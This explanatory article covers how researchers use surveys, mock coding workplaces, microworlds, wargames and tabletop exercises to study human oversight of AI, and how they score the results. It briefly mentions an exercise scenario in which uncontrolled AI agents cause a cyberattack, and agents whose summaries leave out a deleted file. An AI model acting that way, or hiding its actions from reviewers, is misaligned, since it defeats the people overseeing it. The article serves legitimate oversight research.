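# Games and simulated exercises for studying how people oversee AI

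## Why human supervision of AI is studied with games

Human oversight of AI is the work of people who check, approve, correct or stop AI systems. Researchers sometimes study these overseers by interviewing them or analysing records of their work, but often put them in artificial situations instead, such as simulated control rooms, mock programming jobs or invented international crises. Some exercises are surveys that take about twelve minutes, and others are role-played cabinet meetings that take an afternoon. In each, a researcher sets up the situation in advance, including what the AI does or has done, and records how people respond.

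A software developer who works with a coding agent is one such overseer. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by taking actions, such as editing files or sending messages. During a programming task, the agent displays requests to run a command or read a file, and the developer approves or rejects each one. Some of these actions have effects that don't show in the finished code. A command can delete data, and reading a file can expose passwords (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). *From Delegation to Action Approval*, their survey of 203 developers, found that 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code also often approved at least one type of action without close review.

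It is hard to find out how well developers supervise coding agents. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that many people click without looking. That may be right, but a careful developer would also approve nearly all commands, because most are harmless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a developer who reads everything and stops every dangerous command approves 99.9% of requests, while one who reads nothing approves 100%. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the AI has gone wrong, is so low here that an observer could watch both developers for days without seeing a difference.

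Often nobody knows the right answer at the time, either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without much thought. Several had noticed the lapse only after something visibly broke. One started checking again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. If the citation had been less obviously wrong, the user would probably not have noticed the lapse or reported it in a later survey.

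Companies own the detailed records of how people work with AI. Anthropic, for example, could analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. Researchers outside these companies mostly have to ask developers what they do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners.

An experiment gets around all of these obstacles by creating the rare event on purpose. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. This is a planted fault, an error that researchers put into an AI's work so that they know whether the overseer caught it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Such an exact count would be impossible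 in ordinary work, where no one knows how many errors went unnoticed. It is less clear what the same people would have done on their own projects, since they worked in a throwaway environment where a mistake had no consequences for them. Anthropic also used the result to argue for its own automated replacement for the prompts.

### Four jobs of an overseer

"Oversight" commonly covers four jobs, and each goes wrong in its own way. One is approving single actions, where the typical problem is repetition. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

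A person who monitors a running system lets it work and steps in when something looks wrong. This takes sustained attention, because no prompt signals when a decision is due. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* keeps three or four agent sessions going in parallel and checks on them when he needs to, but goes back to approving each item when the work touches other teams. People seem to shift towards monitoring as they gain experience. The Decoder reported from Anthropic's usage data that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more freedom.

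Weighing an AI's advice is different again, because the AI recommends and the person acts. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) gives the example of a parole hearing where the examiner favours release but the AI recommends refusal. The examiner is legally responsible for the decision and has to accept or override the recommendation without knowing which of the two is mistaken.

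Finally, some people decide what an institution does after an AI incident, though they may never see the system itself. In the exercises that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential*, participants play senior members of the US National Security Council after a massive cyberattack that turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents. Using intelligence reports and a list of options from their staff, they must recommend a response to the President. The difficulty is mostly in working out who or what was responsible, because participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

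Wu and colleagues first tried a finer scale with five roles for the user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer), but dropped it because people in the pilot found the options slow and hard to interpret.

### The legal demand for oversight

Legislators have required human oversight of AI without settling how to show that it works. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those for remote biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, override that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

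These duties take effect later than legislators first planned. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. By then, the European standards bodies had published one of the supporting standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Article 14 contains no test of whether oversight is effective. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues more broadly that governance frameworks of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but give little attention to whether a person can realistically do it at each decision. A company that wanted to find out before putting a system on the market would need some kind of trial with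 human overseers.

### The instruments

Researchers have six main kinds of exercise to choose from.

| Instrument | What the player does | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Microworld | Runs a simplified, computer-simulated workplace, such as a process plant, that changes over time and responds to the player | Control actions, switches between manual and automatic control, ratings of trust |
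| Mock workplace | Does realistic job tasks with an AI that makes planted mistakes | Which faults the player catches, and what the player checked |
| Crisis simulation | Makes decisions in an invented emergency with an AI as adviser | The choice, and whether the advice changed it |
| Wargame | Plays a decision-maker in a conflict, where each choice affects what happens next | Moves, messages, and how forceful the responses become |
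| Tabletop exercise | Discusses a scripted crisis in an assigned role, usually over a few turns | Notes on arguments, information requests and recommendations |
| Judging game | Reads AI-written arguments about a question that is hard to check directly, then picks an answer | Whether the verdict matches the known answer, and often the player's confidence |

The mock workplace of Dissanayake and colleagues shows how much a researcher can record. Thirty-six participants completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent delivered correct code, code with a defect that the automatic checks missed, or code that visibly failed the checks. The researchers logged keyboard and mouse activity, tracked where each participant looked and measured pulse. In the tabletop exercises of Smith and colleagues, by contrast, ten to sixteen people talk for two hours, led by a facilitator, and the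 record consists of the notetakers' notes.

The difference reflects a trade-off between control and realism, which Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) faced when designing the wargame about nuclear-armed states described in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*. For an experiment, they needed to assign players to conditions at random, repeat the same starting position many times and change one thing at a time. Each requirement pushed them towards a simpler game. They settled on three fictional countries named after colours, and gave up battlefield realism and the conversation among professional policymakers that a traditional seminar-style wargame offers. In return, they could have thousands of players, and the online version logs every action automatically. In most traditional wargames, human referees decide what each move leads to, so nobody can replay the game under exactly the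 same conditions, and many such games are played only once.

The simplifications Letchford and colleagues made gave their study internal validity, the degree to which a study shows that the factor it varied caused the difference it found. If a researcher gives two randomly assigned groups the same faulty code and shows only one group a warning, and that group catches more faults, the warning is very likely the reason. Ecological validity is the degree to which behaviour in the study matches behaviour in the real setting. A tester who approves a dangerous command in a disposable environment might have read it more carefully on a server that held her employer's data. The study would then have low ecological validity for the behaviour it was meant to measure.

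Judging games and crisis simulations with fixed advice are near the controlled end of this range. The most controlled form is a simulation in which the researcher fixes the AI's behaviour and varies one factor between groups or trials. Microworlds and mock workplaces give the player more freedom, wargames give more still, and tabletop exercises are the most open. This order is rough, and giving up control does not automatically make an exercise more realistic. No official has yet faced the crisis in *Infinite Potential*, so there is no real behaviour to compare with the players'. Smith and colleagues instead defend the format as useful when people do not yet know which factors in a policy problem matter, because the players' questions and disagreements help reveal them.

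Some psychologists have argued that a good microworld largely avoids the trade-off between control and realism. The subtitle of Dörner and Brehmer's *Experiments with computer-simulated microworlds* (1993) describes an escape from both "the narrow straits of the laboratory" and the open sea of the field study. In Funke's restatement of their argument, a simulated plant or town can be faithful to reality while the experimenter still controls the factors that matter. The argument is stronger for the task than for the person doing it. A computer can reproduce the delays and side effects of a real plant, but a volunteer who wrecks the simulated one doesn't face the consequences of wrecking a real one. Some researchers have tried to measure how much such differences change behaviour.

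### A short history

Military gaming came first. Officers and strategists have long used wargames to think through conflicts, mostly to explore scenarios and seldom to collect numbers. Letchford and colleagues are among a group of scholars, active since about 2018, who want to run wargames as experiments. A separate tradition developed in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness fade, leaving the operator least prepared when intervention matters most. In the same decade, psychologists were building computer simulations of industrial production and political processes, which let them watch people manage a complicated system without risk to a real one.

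AI first appeared in these games as equipment. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, adapted a commercial tabletop wargame to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. Five years later, RAND was running exercises about crises involving AI. Its *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes sessions in which fifteen to twenty senior officials played Cabinet members in a scenario where criminals exploited a fictional government-backed model. The mock workplaces with coding agents are more recent still. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three separate origins: aviation, where the person prevents harm; the debate on autonomous weapons, where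 the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the system. The mock workplaces combine these roles, since a developer who clicks "approve" may be performing all three at once.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they fail

These studies also took their vocabulary from human factors. Bonnie Muir wrote in 1987, in a passage that Cancro and colleagues quote, that a supervisor must learn to set trust "to a level corresponding to" the machine's trustworthiness and then use the machine accordingly. Trust calibration is this match between how far a person trusts a system and how far it deserves trust. A developer has well-calibrated trust if she approves an agent's formatting changes, which are almost always right, without reading them, but reads its database commands, which are often wrong. Cancro and colleagues apply the idea to each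 decision, which is a harder standard. A parole examiner who knows that a system is right 99% of the time still can't tell from that whether it is right about a particular case.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely cited review, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude that guides reliance when a system is too complex for its user to understand fully. Reliance is what the person does with the output, such as accepting, checking or overriding it. A tired developer may say in a survey that she distrusts an agent but still approve everything it proposes, combining low trust with high reliance. Lee and See add that reliance is often a matter of degree, although for convenience they treat it as a choice between engaging and disengaging the automation.

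Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides it into two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a developer misses a deleted file that an agent's summary left out. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong guidance, as when an examiner refuses parole because of a mistaken risk score. The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is rejecting output that should have been followed. The paper's example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, followed their own mistaken judgment instead.

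Observing that someone overrode an AI doesn't show whether they were right to, so researchers need to know the correct answer to tell automation bias from justified reliance, or aversion from good sense. Kahn and colleagues therefore gave cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a target identification task with known answers. The cadets answered, saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then answered again. Even when the correct answers are known, counting overrides doesn't distinguish people who can spot bad advice from people who reject all advice. Signal detection measures address this problem.

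## Turning a player's choices into measures of oversight and trust

Suppose an overseer reviews 100 actions by an AI agent, and a researcher has planted faults in 40 of them. The overseer either approves or stops each action, so every decision falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the action was faulty and whether the overseer stopped it.

| | Overseer stops it | Overseer approves it |
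|---|---|---|
| Faulty action (40) | Hit: 32 | Miss: 8 |
| Sound action (60) | False alarm: 6 | Correct approval: 54 |

The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty actions that the overseer stops, here 32/40 = 0.80. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound actions that she stops, here 6/60 = 0.10. A researcher needs both rates, because an overseer who stops every action has a perfect hit rate.

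Overall accuracy depends partly on how many faults the researcher plants. This overseer made 86 correct decisions out of 100. Someone who approved everything without reading would have made 60, or 90 if the researcher had planted only ten faults. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, deal with a similar problem in tests where job candidates may use an AI, since a candidate can paste in the question and submit whatever comes out. They call the success rate of the lowest-effort strategy of this kind the question's "AI floor", and recommend estimating it by simulation before giving anyone the question.

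### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory measures separately how well the overseer can tell faulty actions from sound ones and how readily she stops actions of either kind. It assumes that each action arouses some suspicion and that she stops the action when her suspicion passes a threshold. In this model, suspicion follows a bell curve around a low average for sound actions, and a bell curve of the same width around a higher average for faulty ones.

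Put the average for sound actions at 0 and measure everything in standard deviations. The average for faulty actions then lies at d′, the sensitivity. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.80) ≈ 0.84 and z(0.10) ≈ −1.28. Since 10% of sound actions lie above the threshold, the threshold must be at −z(F) = 1.28. Since 80% of faulty actions lie above it, their average must be z(H) = 0.84 higher still. Hence:

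d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.84 + 1.28 ≈ 2.12

The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages. The midpoint is at 1.06, so c = 1.28 − 1.06 ≈ 0.22. In general:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies these formulas to language models deciding when to act, describes a positive c as conservative. That word can mislead here because the act in this example is stopping the agent, so a positive c means that the overseer is reluctant to stop the AI and therefore lenient towards it. If a researcher counted the approval of sound work as the hit instead, c would have the same size but the opposite sign.

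The hit rate of 80% means that the overseer let through eight of the 40 faulty actions, and the false-alarm rate of 10% means that six of the 60 sound actions were held up. A d′ of zero would mean that the overseer was guessing. A second overseer who also caught 80% of faulty actions but stopped half of all sound ones would have a d′ of only 0.84. Telling her to be stricter wouldn't help much, since she would catch more faulty actions only by stopping more sound ones. She needs training, more time or better information.

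The criterion is closer to a policy choice. If our original overseer kept her d′ of 2.12 but moved to a neutral c of zero, she would catch about 34 of the 40 faults and wrongly stop about nine of the 60 sound actions. Whether two more catches are worth three more wrong stops depends on how much harm a missed fault and a wrong stop each do, and on how rare faults are in the real job.

An experiment on intelligence analysts shows why it helps to measure both d′ and the criterion. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts learned to spot AI-generated images from a training set of 50 generated images and only seven real ones. A set with so few real images could have taught them to answer "AI" more often, which would show up as a shift in the criterion. After training, d′ rose by 0.36, while the criterion moved by a statistically insignificant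 0.12 towards calling images AI-generated, so most of the improvement seems to have been in telling the images apart.

A low d′ can reflect the information available to the overseer as well as the overseer's ability. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection to the search for inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies it to monitoring and distinguishes whether the signs of trouble are accessible and timely from whether the person can notice them. If an agent's summary doesn't mention that it deleted a file, even an excellent reviewer who sees only the summary will score badly.

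These scores are also imprecise. With 40 faults and 60 sound actions, the 95% confidence interval for the example's d′ runs from about 1.5 to 2.7, and the one for c includes zero. A hundred decisions are therefore enough to conclude that this person can detect faults, but not that she leans towards approval. A score also depends on which tasks a person is given. Peh and colleagues note that research on performance tests has found this effect to be large, so a dependable score requires many different tasks.

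Rates of 0 or 1 need a correction because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of stops and 1 to the total in each row of the table. Someone who approved all 100 actions would then have a d′ of about 0.15, which is close to zero, as it should be, and a c of about 2.3.

### When the overseer answers first

Many experiments, like the West Point study, collect one answer before the advice and another after it, so researchers can see what the advice changed. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system.

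Suppose Anna and Ben answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Each gets 70 right at first, and the AI gets 80 right. Each person and the AI are both right on 60 questions and both wrong on ten. They disagree on the other 30, where the AI is right on 20 and the person on ten. Anna and Ben each switch to the AI's answer 17 times, and neither changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| | Anna | Ben |
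|---|---|---|
| Switches where the AI is right (20 cases) | 15 | 10 |
| Switches where the AI is wrong (10 cases) | 2 | 7 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 87% | 87% |
| Switch fraction | 57% | 57% |
| Final accuracy | 83% | 73% |

Anna and Ben agree with the AI equally often, but most of that agreement doesn't come from its advice, because they already agreed with it on 70 questions before seeing its answers. The switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's answer, excludes those 70 questions. It still doesn't distinguish Anna, who switches mostly when the AI is right, from Ben, who switches more readily when it is wrong.

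*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who started out wrong adopts the AI's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who started out right keeps that answer against wrong advice. Anna scores 75% on the first and 80% on the second, while Ben scores 50% and 30%. On this view, appropriate reliance means scoring well on both. The measures leave out cases where the AI confirmed the person's first answer, because nobody can tell from an unchanged answer whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

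Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Researchers divide by different totals to calculate these rates, so comparing them across studies is meaningless without checking the denominators. Anna ended up with the AI's wrong answer on 12 of the 20 questions it got wrong, which makes her over-reliance 60%. Counting only the ten of those questions that she had first answered correctly, it is 20%. The formula in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) divides by all 30 of her initial disagreements with the AI and gives 7%. By the same three methods, her under-reliance is 6%, 25% or 17%.

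Reporting only AI reliance or only self-reliance can make a design look better than it is. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. They followed the AI somewhat more often overall, which raises the overall score whenever the AI is right more often than wrong. The gain therefore looks more like a shift in criterion than in sensitivity.

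The review by Raees and Papangelis covers 22 studies of appropriate reliance on AI advice, selected from 729 search results and mostly published between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance, and only eight reported under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance. Twenty recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a working one. Nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. The average study had about 309 participants, so sample size is less of a weakness than the choice of participants.

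The review included only studies with behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, so it can't show how common such measures are in the wider field. Most of these studies used questions with a fixed right answer, and people could accept or reject the AI's answer. The review found little work on how to score reliance on output that may be only partly right, such as a long report or a program written by an AI.

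Applying these measures to AI agents raises a more basic difficulty. Twenty of the 22 studies collected a first answer before showing the advice, but a developer who approves an agent's commands never writes her own version first. Without a first answer, the researcher can't measure switching and has to go back to hits and false alarms. Requiring a first answer would change the job, because a developer who has already worked out the right command can notice a wrong one much more easily.

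### Asking people how much they trust the AI

Trust is an attitude, so most researchers measure it by asking people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. The most common questionnaire is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven of the statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the AI", and five express distrust. Some researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score.

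Scharowski and colleagues tested whether answers to the trust scale justify a single score. They showed 1,485 people two videos each, one of an AI that worked well and one of an AI that failed. The failing chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The scale easily separated good systems from bad, with average trust of 4.57 for the working chatbot and 2.00 for the failing one. But a single score fitted the answers poorly. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, whereas Jian and colleagues had found about −0.95 and concluded that the two were opposites. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust separately. A middling single score could come from someone who distrusts the AI for good reason or from someone who knows nothing about it.

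The evidence for two scores is good but not conclusive. The two-score model still missed one of the paper's own thresholds for a good fit, and people may simply respond differently to negatively worded statements, as Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge. Participants only watched videos and had no advice to accept or reject, so the study supports the scale as a measure of attitude but doesn't test whether it predicts reliance.

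Experiments suggest that people's stated willingness to rely on an AI only loosely predicts how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between the two was 0.425, so stated willingness accounted for about 18% of the variation. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar gap in a 1994 study, where information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

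In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 participants identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI displayed an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between groups, although groups of 42 may have been too small to reveal a modest difference. However, participants adopted the overconfident (80%) AI's advice 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the AI whose confidence matched its accuracy. Their rate of misuse, meaning following wrong advice, was also higher, at 41% compared with 28%.

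In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants when the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice task. Trust in both AIs fell. People misused the overconfident AI less, but they also rejected more of its good advice, and their overall results did not significantly improve. A fall in reported trust after a warning therefore doesn't prove that oversight improved. Confidence doesn't prove good oversight either, so coding studies have to record it separately from the faults people find.

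A trust rating also can't show whether trust is well calibrated, because it isn't in the same units as the AI's accuracy. If an AI is right 70% of the time, there is no way to tell whether a rating of 5 out of 7 is too much trust. A researcher can measure calibration better by asking participants how many of the AI's next 100 answers they expect to be right, then comparing that estimate with the actual number.

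### The investment game

Economists often measure trust with money. In the investment game, also called the trust game, a player decides how much of a sum to give a partner. The researcher triples that amount, and the partner decides how much to return. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries talked with a chatbot about everyday topics, then played one round with an AI as the partner.

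Each player had 100 points, worth real money. A player who sent 60 to the AI kept 40, and the AI received triple that 60, or 180. The player finished with 130 points if the AI returned half and 40 if it returned nothing. The amount sent measured trust. Players didn't know how the AI would decide or how much it would return, but the researchers told them that it was motivated to maximise its own points.

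Taken literally, those instructions give the AI no reason to return anything, so a player who wanted only points should have sent none. Any points sent therefore reflect some mixture of a belief that the AI would behave better than described, a taste for gambling, and perhaps curiosity. A comparison group whose returns were drawn at random would help separate these motives.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied how humanlike the chatbot was, through its name, tone, response speed and warmth. People rated the version designed to be most humanlike as more humanlike and sent it more messages, but the amounts they entrusted to the AI were almost identical across versions. Further tests indicated that any real difference was smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation. This is strong evidence that, across the whole sample, a more humanlike manner did not make people risk more points. The result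 has little bearing on oversight, because the game contains no work to check. A player who entrusts no points to the AI because they expect it to be selfish may still be right to accept the same model's translation of a letter.

### Gaze and bodily signals

Eye trackers and pulse sensors record continuously without interrupting the task, which makes them attractive for studying people at work. *In the user's eyes we find trust* (Dechant, Lukashova-Sanz and Wahl, 2023) proposes a virtual-reality game in which a player and a robot arm remove spoiled sweets from a box. The arm makes errors in 20% of trials in one condition and 70% in the other. The hypothesis is that people with low trust will watch the arm for longer and glance back and forth more often between the arm and their own side of the box. The paper reports no results.

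A long look is hard to interpret because a developer may stare at a command when she distrusts the agent or when the command is hard to read. Wider pupils and less blinking are associated with mental effort, whatever the reason for it. Anxiety can cause trembling or a faster pulse, but trust may have no distinctive bodily sign, so Dechant and colleagues prefer the cautious label "trust-related" for such measurements.

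Gaze is more useful for explaining why an overseer missed an error. If she never looked at the faulty line, a clearer display might have helped. If she read it for ten seconds and approved it anyway, she probably needed more knowledge or a reason to doubt it.

### Scoring escalation

Crisis games often have no planted fault and no known right answer, so researchers record how forceful the players' responses are, usually with a ranked menu. A simple menu might give 1 point for a diplomatic protest, 2 for sanctions, 3 for a cyberattack, 4 for a conventional strike and 5 for a nuclear strike. Researchers can then compare the scores of groups that received different advice from an AI.

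The ranking depends on judgements that aren't visible in the final number. One is the order of the actions, since a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals could well be more serious than a strike on an empty airfield. Another is the distance between steps. Suppose one team imposes sanctions twice and then launches a nuclear weapon, while another makes three conventional strikes. Their averages are 3 and 4, so the team that started a nuclear war appears more restrained. If a nuclear strike counts for 20 points instead of 5, that team's average rises to 8 and it appears less restrained. Researchers can reduce the problem by fixing the ranking before the game, reporting the most forceful move beside the average, and checking whether their conclusion holds under other reasonable weights.

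A binary choice, such as whether to launch, avoids the question of how far apart the options are, but it discards much of what happened. A team that debated a launch for an hour and decided against it gets the same score as one that never considered it. When launches are rare, a small sample gives only a very rough estimate of how often they happen. One launch among 20 teams is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%.

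Tabletop exercises mostly produce talk, which researchers have to code, for instance by marking each time someone proposes force, asks for evidence or suggests waiting. Two people should code the same material independently, because coders can disagree a lot. When two of the researchers in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' project applied 38 labels to 100 participants' written comments about the chatbot, their average agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the labels were rare, which lowers that figure, and a shorter list would probably improve agreement. But coding preserves players' reasons. In RAND's cyberattack exercises, a score for forcefulness alone would not have shown how much the players' responses depended on whom they blamed.

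A forceful response isn't necessarily a failure of oversight, and a mild one may come from blindly following a cautious AI. Researchers need to record separately whether and when a player passes the problem to a superior, because a player can do that without using any force.

The table pairs each measure with the question it can answer.

| Measure | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Hit rate and false-alarm rate | What share of faults does the overseer stop, and what share of sound work? |
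| Sensitivity, d′ | How well can the overseer tell faulty actions from sound ones? |
| Criterion, c | Does the overseer lean towards stopping or approving? |
| Raw agreement | How often do the final answers of person and AI match? |
| Switch fraction | How often does a person who disagrees give way to the AI? |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance | How often does the person accept wrong advice or reject correct advice? |
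| Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | Does the person give way when the AI is right, and hold firm when it is wrong? |
| Trust questionnaire | How much trust, and how much distrust, does the person report? |
| Investment game | How much will the person risk on the AI returning a share? |
| Gaze and bodily signals | Where did the person look, and how hard were they working? |
| Ranked option menu | How forceful was the response, on the researcher's ranking? |
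| Binary launch choice | Did the player take the most drastic step? |
| Coded discussion | What reasons and alternatives did the players raise? |

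## Simulated control tasks with an automated partner

Hits and false alarms are easiest to count when cases arrive one at a time, but pilots and plant operators supervise systems that keep changing while they also handle other duties. Psychologists built simulations called microworlds to reproduce this kind of work, usually with an automated aid that fails at times the researcher has chosen.

### How a microworld works

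The flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) is a simple example. A student sat at a screen divided into four parts. In one part, the student continuously used a joystick to keep a drifting circle lined up with a target. Another showed a map, and the student pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker. A third held gauges, and if a gauge entered its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press a button before the gauge returned to normal by itself. In the fourth, a computerised aid announced each event and told the student what to do.

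Skitka's *Automation*, a fuller account of the experiment written for NASA, gives the settings. The eight flights lasted just over eight minutes each and contained 100 events in total. The aid failed to announce six of them, and on six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments never were, so they could always catch a failure by glancing at the right part of the screen. Nobody could schedule failures like this in a real cockpit, or guarantee that the other instruments were right.

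Dörner and Brehmer recommended this combination of a changing situation and full control over it as a middle way between laboratory and field. According to Funke, psychologists also took up such tasks because IQ tests predicted performance outside academic settings poorly. The case for microworlds applies only partly to the flight task. When a student misses a gauge, it resets and the flight continues as before, whereas in a fuller microworld a mistake changes what the player faces next.

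### Attention drawn elsewhere

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, varied how consistently an automated routine detected malfunctions. Forty people flew a computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while the routine monitored the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch any malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

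After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Parasuraman and his colleagues called this complacency. Some people in the constant group had automation that was always at the low reliability level, which suggests that steady performance can make people relax even when it isn't very good.

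When participants only had to monitor the automation, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not its record was steady. They could evidently recognise a malfunction when they looked for one. In the fuller task, they seem to have been occupied with steering and fuel, and to have had no reason to turn their attention back to the automation when its record was steady.

That explanation should apply to other work in which people monitor one thing while doing another. The 20-minute figure probably won't, because it depends on how demanding the other tasks are and how often failures occur. Running several coding agents at once is more like the fuller task, so a trial that gives reviewers only one agent to watch could make their oversight look much better than it is in practice.

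### Missed events and wrong instructions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people miss such events because monitoring is tedious or because they have an aid. Half of the 80 students flew with the aid and half without it, and all faced the same events. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, the aided students missed an average of 2.44 (41%), while the unaided students missed 0.18 (3%). Boredom alone can't explain that gap, since both groups had the same dull task.

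Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated these results as a warning about modern cockpit design. Students without automation did outperform those with it, as the published abstract reports, but only on the events where the aid failed. Readers can reconstruct the scores for all 100 events from Skitka's averages.

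| Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than unaided students on ordinary events and about six fewer on the others, a net gain of five. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, this advantage would have disappeared once the aid failed on about 20 events in 100. In practice, they would probably have noticed so many failures and relied on the aid less.

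The scores also count every error the same, although in a real aircraft one wrongly followed instruction could outweigh hundreds of prompt responses.

When asked, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94% of events, but they guessed 81%, and their guess for how often its instructions were correct was similarly low. By this measure they trusted the aid too little, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility followed more of the wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. But they answered that question after flying, so some may have been trying to explain their own behavior.

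Skitka points out that a person who follows a wrong instruction from the aid may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and given more weight to the aid. Researchers can't tell which from button presses alone, but an eye tracker could help.

The ten-second limit on gauges probably widened the gap between the groups, because a student who checked every 15 seconds could miss an event. Someone reviewing a document has no such deadline. The students also flew for course credit and had only two five-minute practice runs. The experiment is strong evidence that an aid can make people miss what they would otherwise have seen, but 41% isn't an estimate of how often this happens to pilots or programmers.

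### A second person and better training

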